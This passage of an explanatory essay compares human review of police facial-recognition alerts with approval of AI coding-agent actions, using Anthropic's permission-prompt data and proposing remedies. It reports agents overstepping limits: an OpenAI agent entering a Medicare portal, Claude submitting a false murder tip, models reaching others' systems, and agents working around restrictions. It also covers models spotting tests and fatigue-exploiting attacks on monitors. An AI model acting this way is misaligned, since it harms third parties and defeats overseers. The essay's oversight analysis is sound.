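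Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens made a more modest proposal to a House of Lords committee in 2021, quoted in Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*. They warned that too much deference to the system could make a human-led decision automated in practice, and they wanted police to monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers depart from its advice. This would be easier than a full test, but with software as accurate as London's it would have the same weakness as the Information Commissioner's warning about routine agreement.

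### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects to how a human decision assigns responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

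One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the design of the control room had misled them.

Something similar could happen to people who handle police alerts. The principal of Kenwood High School missed a cancellation that was easy to overlook. The students are suing individual officials as well as the organisations involved, so a court may have to decide how to divide the responsibility.

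The law can also hold the reviewer's organisation responsible. In England and Wales, a chief officer of police is liable for wrongful acts that officers commit in the course of their duties, and the Metropolitan Police paid Thompson's settlement. This gives the organisation that chose the software and trained the reviewers a financial reason to improve both. Removing the reviewer would not necessarily make the supplier accountable, and could make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

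That reply works better for compensation than for discipline or public criticism, which can still fall on one officer. It also depends on the victim bringing a claim. Elish's argument is therefore a good reason to be suspicious when an organisation names a reviewer as responsible but itself controls the screen, staffing and deadline.

### Is an alert enough for reasonable suspicion?

Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in September 2025, according to Computer Weekly, that an alert alone is not enough for reasonable suspicion, because it may be wrong. Police in England and Wales may ask anyone questions, but without reasonable suspicion the person does not have to answer. So when officers first approach someone after an alert, they should treat the person as free not to cooperate.

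The Metropolitan Police accepts part of this in its policy's rule on arrests, searches and detention. But officers may threaten to arrest someone who uses their right not to cooperate, as they did with Thompson. If refusing makes officers more suspicious, the freedom to refuse is worth much less.

A good legal reply to Yeung and Li is that reasonable suspicion is a fairly low standard. In *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam* (1970), the Privy Council described suspicion as a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking. Officers can sometimes act on a tip from an informant, and an alert that is right 199 times in 200 is probably better evidence of identity than most tips. If the person on the watchlist is wanted for arrest, a court might well decide that an alert and an officer's own comparison of the faces were together enough for reasonable suspicion.

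That reply assumes that the officer has made the comparison and believes the result. Under O'Hara, the officer must actually suspect the person and have reasonable grounds for doing so. An officer can have some doubt and still suspect someone, but if the doubt is strong enough to end the suspicion, the software's good record cannot make up for it. Existing police law therefore requires a particular officer to have reached a conclusion about a particular person, which Article 14 and the 2025 Act leave vague.

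The reply is also only about identity, and some people on watchlists are under court restrictions but not wanted for arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, according to the Home Office, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions. The match itself was not evidence that any of the other 79 had done something wrong, though police may have had good reasons to check on them.

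## What carries over to fast-acting AI agents?

Reviewing an AI agent differs from reviewing a police alert because the reviewer decides whether the software itself may act, rather than whether officers should. The agent proposes a step, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment, and waits until a person allows or refuses it.

The best data on this arrangement come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent wrote a command to delete branches from a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A reviewer would have had to read the command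 carefully enough to notice where it would take effect.

### Approving, watching or checking afterwards

A person can also oversee an agent without approving each action.

| | Approve each action | Watch and interrupt | Read the logs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is slow | The agent waits | The action goes ahead | The action has already happened |
| What the person can still do | Prevent the action | Stop the next one | Repair the damage and report it |

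Requiring approval is safer when a person doesn't respond in time, because the agent waits for their decision. If the person only watches, the agent continues unless they interrupt, which brings back deadline pressure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. Someone watching a typical turn has less time than that to notice a mistake and interrupt. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, and it is hard to watch a screen closely for that long.

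*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works, however capable it is. Even a very capable agent could therefore ask permission before every action, if someone had time to answer each request.

### How many hours of review?

If an agent proposes *a* actions an hour and a person needs *s* seconds to understand each one, every hour of the agent's work requires

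$$\frac{a \times s}{3600}$$

hours of review. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. The table shows how long it would take to review 20 hours of an agent's work at some invented rates.

| Actions an hour | 5 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| 240 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 40 hours | 160 hours |

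If an agent takes 60 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, one person could keep up with two agents but would have no time for anything else. Real agents ask for approval less often, because some actions, such as reading files in Claude Code, don't need permission. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that developers face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day in permission prompts. At 30 seconds each, 200 decisions would take an hour and 40 minutes.

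Street alerts queue up while they wait for review, whereas an agent that waits for approval gets less done. Suppose an agent takes 15 seconds to prepare each action. Without review, it would complete 240 actions an hour. With a 30-second review per action it would complete 80, and with a five-second review, 180. A hasty reviewer therefore gets more than twice as much work out of the agent as a careful one, and on most days nothing goes wrong as a result.

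### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says that such a high rate suggests many of them are clicking through by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether a reviewer is catching dangerous proposals. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who refused all ten, along with 20 safe ones, would approve 97%. So would a reviewer who refused 30 at random, and that reviewer would usually let all ten dangerous ones through. The high acceptance rate for London's police alerts has the same limitation.

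The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI classifier that can block an agent's actions. The table is calculated from the totals Anthropic reports.

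| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, compared with 89% for the automated check. If either could have blocked a command, the combined rate would have been 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. They refused only 5% of the commands that the automated check missed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful.

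The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them, the same share that ordinary users refuse of all prompts, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2, where zero means refusing at random. The students in Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching experiment scored between 1.0 and 1.2.

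These testers had less to lose than a programmer working on their own project, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to show that its product needs fewer interruptions. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous, and the true rate could be several times higher and still be poor.

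Evidence from real use suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

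In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with the automated check as the default. Many users had already turned off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

The automated check has limits too. In an earlier test, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but the experiment suggests that careful review is less common than this advice implies.

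### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

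Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed. The Decoder is more sceptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months of signing up is not a typical user.

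People most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or correct it (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm is not a separate reason among the five most common, although some corrections may have prevented it. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how often people catch harmful actions, and neither does the approval rate.

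Human involvement also seems to decrease as the work gets harder. For agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the model detects its own uncertainty, but not when it makes a mistake with confidence.

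Most of these data come from the company that sells the agent. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside researchers chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome answers. A Stanford University group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations with Claude but varied in how much of its output they understood, so someone can direct a task without being able to judge the result. More than half of the conversations involved work that affects others or is hard to undo.

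Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its later experiment supports that argument, at least for routine prompts. But the company has not shown that people who watch and interrupt catch more dangerous actions than people who approve them one at a time.

### Months to find a mistake

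Two incidents in 2026 show how long an agent's action can go unnoticed when nobody reviews it at the time. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

| | Philadelphia police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
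| The agent acted | 18 July | 18 June |
| The company found out | 28 September | Mid-August |
| The company told the authorities | 7 October | 10 September |
| Total delay | 81 days | 84 days |

The Philadelphia dates come from a police statement that Hutchinson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports the date that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave for the Medicare access. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of when it found the activity.

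The Philadelphia model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had forbidden several actions, such as logging in or making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. A person who knew that software had written this could have seen within seconds that it was false. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

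The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached detectives, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not explain why it went to spam, so we can't tell whether a person or a filter stopped it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

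*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent in Australia accessed both public and non-public files. Albanese said in September that it was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

Detection accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI took nearly four more weeks to tell the government, and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. At Kenwood High School, too, the people who needed a message did not act on it in time.

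The incidents are evidence about relying on logs. They don't show that approval fails, because nobody seems to have been approving these actions one by one. A wrongly stopped passer-by can object at once, but the police in Philadelphia had the tip in their records for 81 days without knowing it was false.

Reading everything afterwards is not realistic either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, which staff found in August. The company then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This wider search found no further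 incidents as serious.

Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 153,000 hours, or some 85 years of full-time work. In log review on this scale, software therefore picks out suspicious cases for people to check, which creates another stream of AI alerts.

### Where the comparison with alerts holds

Like London's police reviewers, people who oversee programming agents probably see few dangerous suggestions. The testers' falling catch rate fits the low-prevalence effect found in the face-matching experiments. Tiredness could also explain it, since the longer sessions contained more prompts.

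Feedback is poor in both cases, and for agents it is also lopsided. A programmer who refuses a safe command notices the lost time immediately, but one who approves a command that exposes a password may not find out for months, if ever. People therefore learn from day-to-day experience to expect delays when they refuse and little harm when they approve. Programmers do learn quickly whether code works, because they can run it, but working code can still send data to the wrong place.

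The pressure to keep pace is similar too. Police reviewers may lose a suspect if they hesitate, and programmers get less work done. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. That may be because the most productive teams adopted it first, but the figure still gives managers a reason to discourage slow review.

### What makes an agent easier to review

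Reviewers can usually pause an AI agent while they think, whereas a pedestrian keeps walking. Pausing removes most of the deadline pressure, but not the pressure of having many alerts to review. Exceptions include an agent repairing a website that has gone down or trading in a moving market, where the delay itself does harm.

Extra time should also help more with reviewing an agent's commands than with comparing faces. People comparing strangers' faces make many mistakes even with no time limit, because the photographs may not contain enough information or the reviewer may lack the ability to use it. A reviewer who is unsure about a command can often find the answer, given the time and willingness to look up what the command does, check who owns the file or ask a colleague.

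Many of an agent's mistakes can be undone, unlike a wrongful police stop. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent taking 60 actions an hour would take about one irreversible action every two hours, so a person would have time to read each one properly.

The user of an agent may also have information that the software lacks, because they know what they asked for and what they meant. An officer comparing faces doesn't have this advantage, having never met the person on the watchlist. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its automated check, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who had only wanted to tidy their own computer could have corrected that mistake.

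The 1,053 testers in the experiment had little chance to use this advantage, because they were not working on their own projects and the dangerous command was unrelated to any instruction they had given. The experiment showed that people overlook obvious dangers when they answer many prompts, but it is weaker evidence about how well they recognise a misunderstanding of their own request.

### What makes it harder

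A reviewer checking a face match can immediately start comparing the two photographs on the screen, but the danger in an agent's command may depend on facts that aren't shown. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. As in a false face match, the software chose the closest candidate, but here the reviewer has nothing on the screen to check that choice against.

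An agent's actions also build on one another, while each police alert mostly stands alone. An agent might copy a customer list into a private project folder and, 40 prompts later, propose publishing the folder. Each step could look reasonable, and the second prompt might not mention the list. A reviewer has to remember or reconstruct what they approved earlier.

A chain can give the reviewer several chances to stop it, but only if the steps look dangerous. With a 13.6% chance of catching each of five dangerous steps, the chance of catching at least one is

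$$1 - 0.864^5 \approx 52\%$$

This assumes that each decision is independent of the others, which is optimistic for someone who has got into the habit of clicking "allow". If every step looks harmless, the extra chances help very little.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. The second agent receives the first one's instruction as though a user had given it, so an action nobody requested can look authorised. Anthropic's automated check therefore examines the task at handover and the second agent's later actions. A person who sees only the final command lacks context, as the officers sent to Kenwood did.

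An agent can also explain itself in fluent prose. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the automated check so that a persuasive justification cannot sway it. A human reviewer normally sees those messages, which may help them understand a difficult command. But in the face-matching experiments, a single word beside two photographs shifted people's answers, and a well-written paragraph could plausibly influence a reviewer more.

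If a reviewer rejects a face match, the person walks on, but an agent that cannot do something one way may try another. The reviewer may then have to recognise the same unwanted result in a different form. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for cases in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's automated mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the user resumes reviewing an agent that has already repeatedly proposed things it should not do.

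Finally, an agent's record in tests may be a poor guide to what reviewers will face. Facial recognition software compares the faces of staff on a test watchlist as it would anyone else's, but an AI agent may be able to tell that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. An agent that behaves better when it detects a test could make dangerous proposals look rarer than they are, and an organisation might then assign too few reviewers or tell them to expect no trouble. Planting a dangerous command in a prompt, as Anthropic did, still tests the reviewer, because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

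## What would make a short review worth having?

Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, but a low catch rate doesn't by itself make a reviewer useless. Review is worthwhile if rejecting false alerts prevents more harm than the reviewer causes by rejecting correct ones and delaying the rest. Compared with acting on every alert, the net value of reviewing *N* alerts is

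$$N\,[(1-p)\,C\,W - p\,L\,M - D]$$

where *p*, *C* and *L* are precision before review, the catch rate and the loss rate, as before. *W* is the harm of a wrongful stop, *M* is the harm of a missed suspect, and *D* is the average cost of delay and staff time per alert.

Suppose a reviewer has a catch rate of 50% and a loss rate of 5%. The table shows what this reviewer does with 1,000 alerts from an inaccurate system and 1,000 from an accurate one.

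| | 20% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 800 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 200 | 990 |
| False alerts caught | 400 | 5 |
| Correct alerts lost | 10 | about 50 |
| Review breaks even if a wrongful stop is | 1/40 as harmful as a missed suspect | 10 times as harmful as a missed suspect |

Almost anyone would want the review with the inaccurate system, but with the accurate one it is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a wrongful stop is about ten times as bad as a missed suspect. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and at that ratio the review does about as much good as harm. But Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, which does much more harm than a short conversation in the street.

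The break-even figures don't include delay. If the delay from review lets another 2% of the accepted suspects get away, the police lose about 19 more people in the accurate case, and a wrongful stop would have to be almost 14 times as bad for review to break even.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking figures that software has read from documents. If all errors are equally costly, review is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a correct result by enough to justify its cost. In the accurate case above, review would lower the share of correct decisions from 99% to about 94.5%, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were free.

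The harm from a wrongful stop or a missed suspect varies from case to case. A wrongful stop may be a two-minute chat or an encounter with armed police, and a missed suspect may be wanted for murder or due a routine check on a court order. Police may also find a missed suspect later, but they can't undo a wrongful stop. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows how much the cost assigned to a miss matters in a simulation of an environmental AI system. Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer cost slightly more than full automation when each miss cost 5 units, but 78% less when each miss cost 100.

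### Fewer doubtful alerts

A higher threshold removes the weakest matches before anyone has to judge them. It would have prevented all nine wrong stops in Soho and Romford, but it would also have removed two correct matches.

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket cooperative, began a trial of live facial recognition in 25 shops in 2024. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that the cooperative raised the required match score from 90% to 92.5% after misidentification harmed people in two cases. It made other adjustments too, so any improvement can't be attributed to the higher threshold alone. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the current threshold as 93%.

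The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports that 1,208 of the trial's 1,742 alerts (69%) were confirmed matches, although every alert had scored at least 90%. So a score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that the match is right, and a reviewer who reads it that way will trust weak matches too much.

With a higher threshold, more people on the watchlist score just below it and walk past without an alert. These misses are hard to see, and no reviewer can correct them. Raising the threshold also makes review less valuable, because it moves the system from the left column of the table towards the right.

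### Making a slow decision less costly

If officers only watch the person until the review is over, the reviewer gains time. In the walking example, following the person discreetly for 30 seconds would extend the review from 9 seconds to 39.

At Foodstuffs South Island, a related supermarket cooperative, two trained staff check each match and then decide how to respond, which may mean observing the person, contacting the police or intervening (RNZ, 2025). Observing someone after the check is weaker than doing so during it, but the option shows that staff can accept a match without immediately confronting the person.

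No experiment appears to have compared watching people with stopping them. The London trials suggest that officers would need a clear rule not to intervene early. Following people takes officers away from other work and intrudes on those who have done nothing wrong.

For AI agents, the equivalent is a reversible step. An agent can edit a copy of a file, save an email as a draft or work in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes can't spread. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Sandboxing reduces the reviewer's workload as well as deadline pressure, but only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

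Irreversible actions can wait until a person decides. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) treats reversibility as the most important of five tests for how freely security software should act, because a mistake that can be undone does only limited harm. Ghanem also compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs. If there isn't enough time, asking for approval is pointless, and the organisation must either authorise the action in advance, within limits, or not automate it.

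The quality of limits set in advance depends on who sets them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own rules for an agent blocked less of its overreach than people who approved each action, by 25 percentage points in the initial sample. Only 16 of the 94 people in that sample were in the group that wrote rules. Those who approved each action still allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they saw, so neither method was reliable.

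Holding an action also does little good if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing file problems and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

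A safe default limits the harm when nobody answers in time. Under Foodstuffs North Island's rules, staff take no action unless two people confirm the match. But a timeout then has the same effect as a rejection, even when the alert is correct. At 20% precision, reviewers who ran out of time on a random tenth of the 1,000 alerts would avoid acting on 80 false alerts and lose 20 correct ones. At 99% precision, they would avoid acting on one false alert and lose 99 correct ones.

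Doing nothing by default can be unsafe. If an intruder is copying data from a computer, waiting for approval gives the intruder more time. Software could disconnect the computer at once and reconnect it automatically unless someone extends the block. The owner would have to accept a short interruption, and this approach makes sense only if the owner has tested that reconnection works.

### Getting independent judgements

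Suppose two reviewers must both accept an alert, and neither sees the other's answer. If each rejects 50% of false alerts and 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 75% of false alerts and almost 10% of correct ones. If 20% of 1,000 alerts are correct, the second reviewer catches 200 more false alerts and rejects about 10 more correct ones. If 99% are correct, the second reviewer catches only two or three more false alerts and rejects about 47 more correct ones.

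Ghanem proposes a way to measure how far two reviewers make the same mistakes, the ratio of errors that actually get past both checks to the number expected if the checks were independent:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of errors both miss}}{\text{share the first misses} \times \text{share the second misses}}$$

If each reviewer misses half of the false alerts and their misses are independent, both will miss 25% of them. If both actually miss 37.5%, which is 1.5 times as many (ρ = 1.5), the pair catches 62.5% instead of 75%.

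English breast screening shows that independent double checking is possible on a large scale. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed X-rays of 1.07 million women, with two experts independently examining each woman's images. A police force could have two people review an alert at the same time, so the check would take only as long as the slower reviewer needs. It would still take twice the staff time, so adding a second reviewer is a poor way to deal with load pressure.

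Reviewers can also commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which this reduced overreliance on AI. But Hua and colleagues' participants answered first and still gave up many correct answers when the software's answer differed.

When a police alert appears, the reviewer already knows that the software has found a match. The operator could weaken that hint by mixing in pairs that scored below the threshold, so that seeing two photographs no longer implies a match. The screen could then show the score after the reviewer has answered, which would preserve the benefit that Mueller and colleagues found in showing it. Reviewing the extra pairs takes time, so this approach suits quiet deployments better than busy ones.

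When an AI agent proposes a command, the reviewer could say what it will do before reading the agent's explanation. That would be tedious for routine commands but reasonable for one that deletes a customer database.

### Testing, choosing and resting reviewers

Planted test cases let an operator measure reviewers' performance without waiting years for enough real errors. They also give reviewers practice at spotting rare mistakes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that airports routinely add simulated threats to the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. Such tests do not guarantee good performance, though. The same paper mentions an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

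Police could plant false matches using photographs of volunteers who look alike. They could measure the loss rate with the test watchlist of known staff, which the College of Policing calls a "Blue Watchlist". Every planted alert would need a hidden marker that stops it from reaching officers in the street. Otherwise a test could cause the kind of armed response that followed the cancelled alert at Kenwood.

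Operators should plant correct matches as well as false ones and count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, because a test with only false matches would reward reviewers for rejecting everything.

Reviewers of an accurate system need a lot of testing. At London's precision of 99.5%, a reviewer who catches half of the false matches must wrongly reject no more than about 0.25% of the correct ones to break even, assuming both kinds of error do equal harm. To show this with 95% confidence, the reviewer would have to accept about 1,200 planted correct matches in a row, by the standard formula for a test with no errors. A force could pool results from many reviewers, but the average might hide a bad one.

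Planted cases are harder to design for agents, because people may disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), an AI model judged 125 agent actions in three roles. As a "pragmatic" reviewer, it called 87 safe, and as a "cautious" one, only 45. This disagreement suggests starting with commands that no sensible user would allow, although the study's reviewers were not human.

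Choosing reviewers who are good at comparing faces is more promising than asking everyone to be careful. The reviewer in the opening example, with a sensitivity of about 1.6, could catch only 25% of false alerts at a loss rate of 1%. Someone with a sensitivity of 2.5 could catch 57% at the same loss rate. At 99% precision, that reviewer would catch about six false alerts and lose about ten correct ones in every 1,000 alerts, which many people would consider a fair exchange.

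The evidence for selecting skilled reviewers comes mainly from the tests described earlier, in which specialist examiners and super-recognisers did much better than ordinary passport staff. Nobody seems to have tested whether selected reviewers make better decisions on live police alerts. Skilled people are also scarce, though they could review alerts from several sites remotely if the connection were fast enough.

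Reviewers need to keep training after they get the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular practice without AI and rotation between tasks. It also recommends separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval. A programmer who reviews their own agent while rushing to finish a project benefits from approving its work, although they also know best what they asked for.

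Evidence from breast screening is against setting a fixed limit on alerts per reviewer to guard against tiredness. As experts read 200 cases without a long break, they kept detecting cancer just as well. The share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that such experts should choose the length of their own sessions.

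Those experts also set their own pace, and finding cancer was their main job. Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate fell during long sessions, were answering prompts that interrupted other work. For police alerts, limiting how many arrive at once probably matters more than limiting the total per shift, since London's reviewers may wait hours for a single alert.

When alerts come too quickly, someone has to decide which ones to check. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this by assigning the reviewer's time a value equal to the harm of keeping other work waiting. As the queue grows, that value rises, and the reviewer should check only items with a higher risk of error. A police force could apply the same reasoning by suspending low-priority watchlist categories during a rush, instead of expecting reviewers to check everything in half the time.

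### Sending people only the consequential actions

Automatic screening applies this idea to agents. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. A screen that flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones, roughly the rates Anthropic found in separate tests, would send a person about 129 actions. About 69% of these would be dangerous, compared with 1% of the original 10,000. The person would have time to read each one and would no longer expect every proposal to be safe.

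Turan's simulation suggests how much a lighter load could help. It assumes that a reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further review, down to 20%. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. This benefit follows from the assumed tiredness, so the simulation can't show how quickly real people tire. It also shows how an attacker could exploit tiredness by hiding one harmful action among dozens of harmless ones.

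Screening is risky because people never see what the screen wrongly allows. In the example, 11 dangerous actions would go ahead without human review. If someone also checked a random 1% of the allowed actions, they would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of the 11. Random checks are still useful for estimating the error rate over a long period, but they can't replace the missing protection.

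Developers can instead test the screen by attacking it. Anthropic had a safety company, Apollo Research, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the screen, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more convincing. The screen should also never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To go ahead with one, users have to leave the automated mode or run the command themselves, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "allow".

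A screen that looks only at single actions may miss a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. In the earlier example of the copied customer list, the request to publish the folder should show that the folder contains the list.

What gets sent to a reviewer should also depend on whether a person can help. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested a method that sends cases to people when their answer is likely to improve the decision, rather than whenever the software is unsure. With the same amount of human time, it led to better decisions on average than two existing methods. If two photographs are too blurred for anyone to compare, a reviewer's guess adds nothing, and the officer might do better to wait for another image.

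The table brings together how the remedies apply to each kind of pressure and to agents.

| Remedy | Deadline pressure | Load pressure | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold or automatic screen | No extra time per alert | Strong help | Useful, but hides what the screen misses |
| Mild first step | Strong help | Little help | Sandboxes, drafts and copies |
| Holding irreversible actions | Helps if waiting is safe | Can create a queue | Strong fit, if the prompt shows the effect |
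| Safe timeout default | Limits harm from lateness | Limits harm from a backlog | Strong fit, except in emergencies |
| Second, independent reviewer | Only if both look at once | Makes it worse | For rare, serious actions |
| Judging before seeing the answer | Uses up seconds | Adds work | For serious actions |
| Planted test cases | Can measure its effect | Adds some work | Already tried by Anthropic |
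| Skilled reviewers | Better use of the same time | Fewer mistakes per alert | Needs knowledge of the task |
| Limits on arrivals | Helps if a queue is the cause | Strong help | Fewer prompts or slower agents |

### What should operators publish?

For each alert, an operator should record when it arrived, what the reviewer decided and when, when the chance to act ended, whether anyone acted before the decision, and the outcome. Published figures should include the median review time and the times for the slowest tenth of reviews, because an average can hide decisions that came too late.

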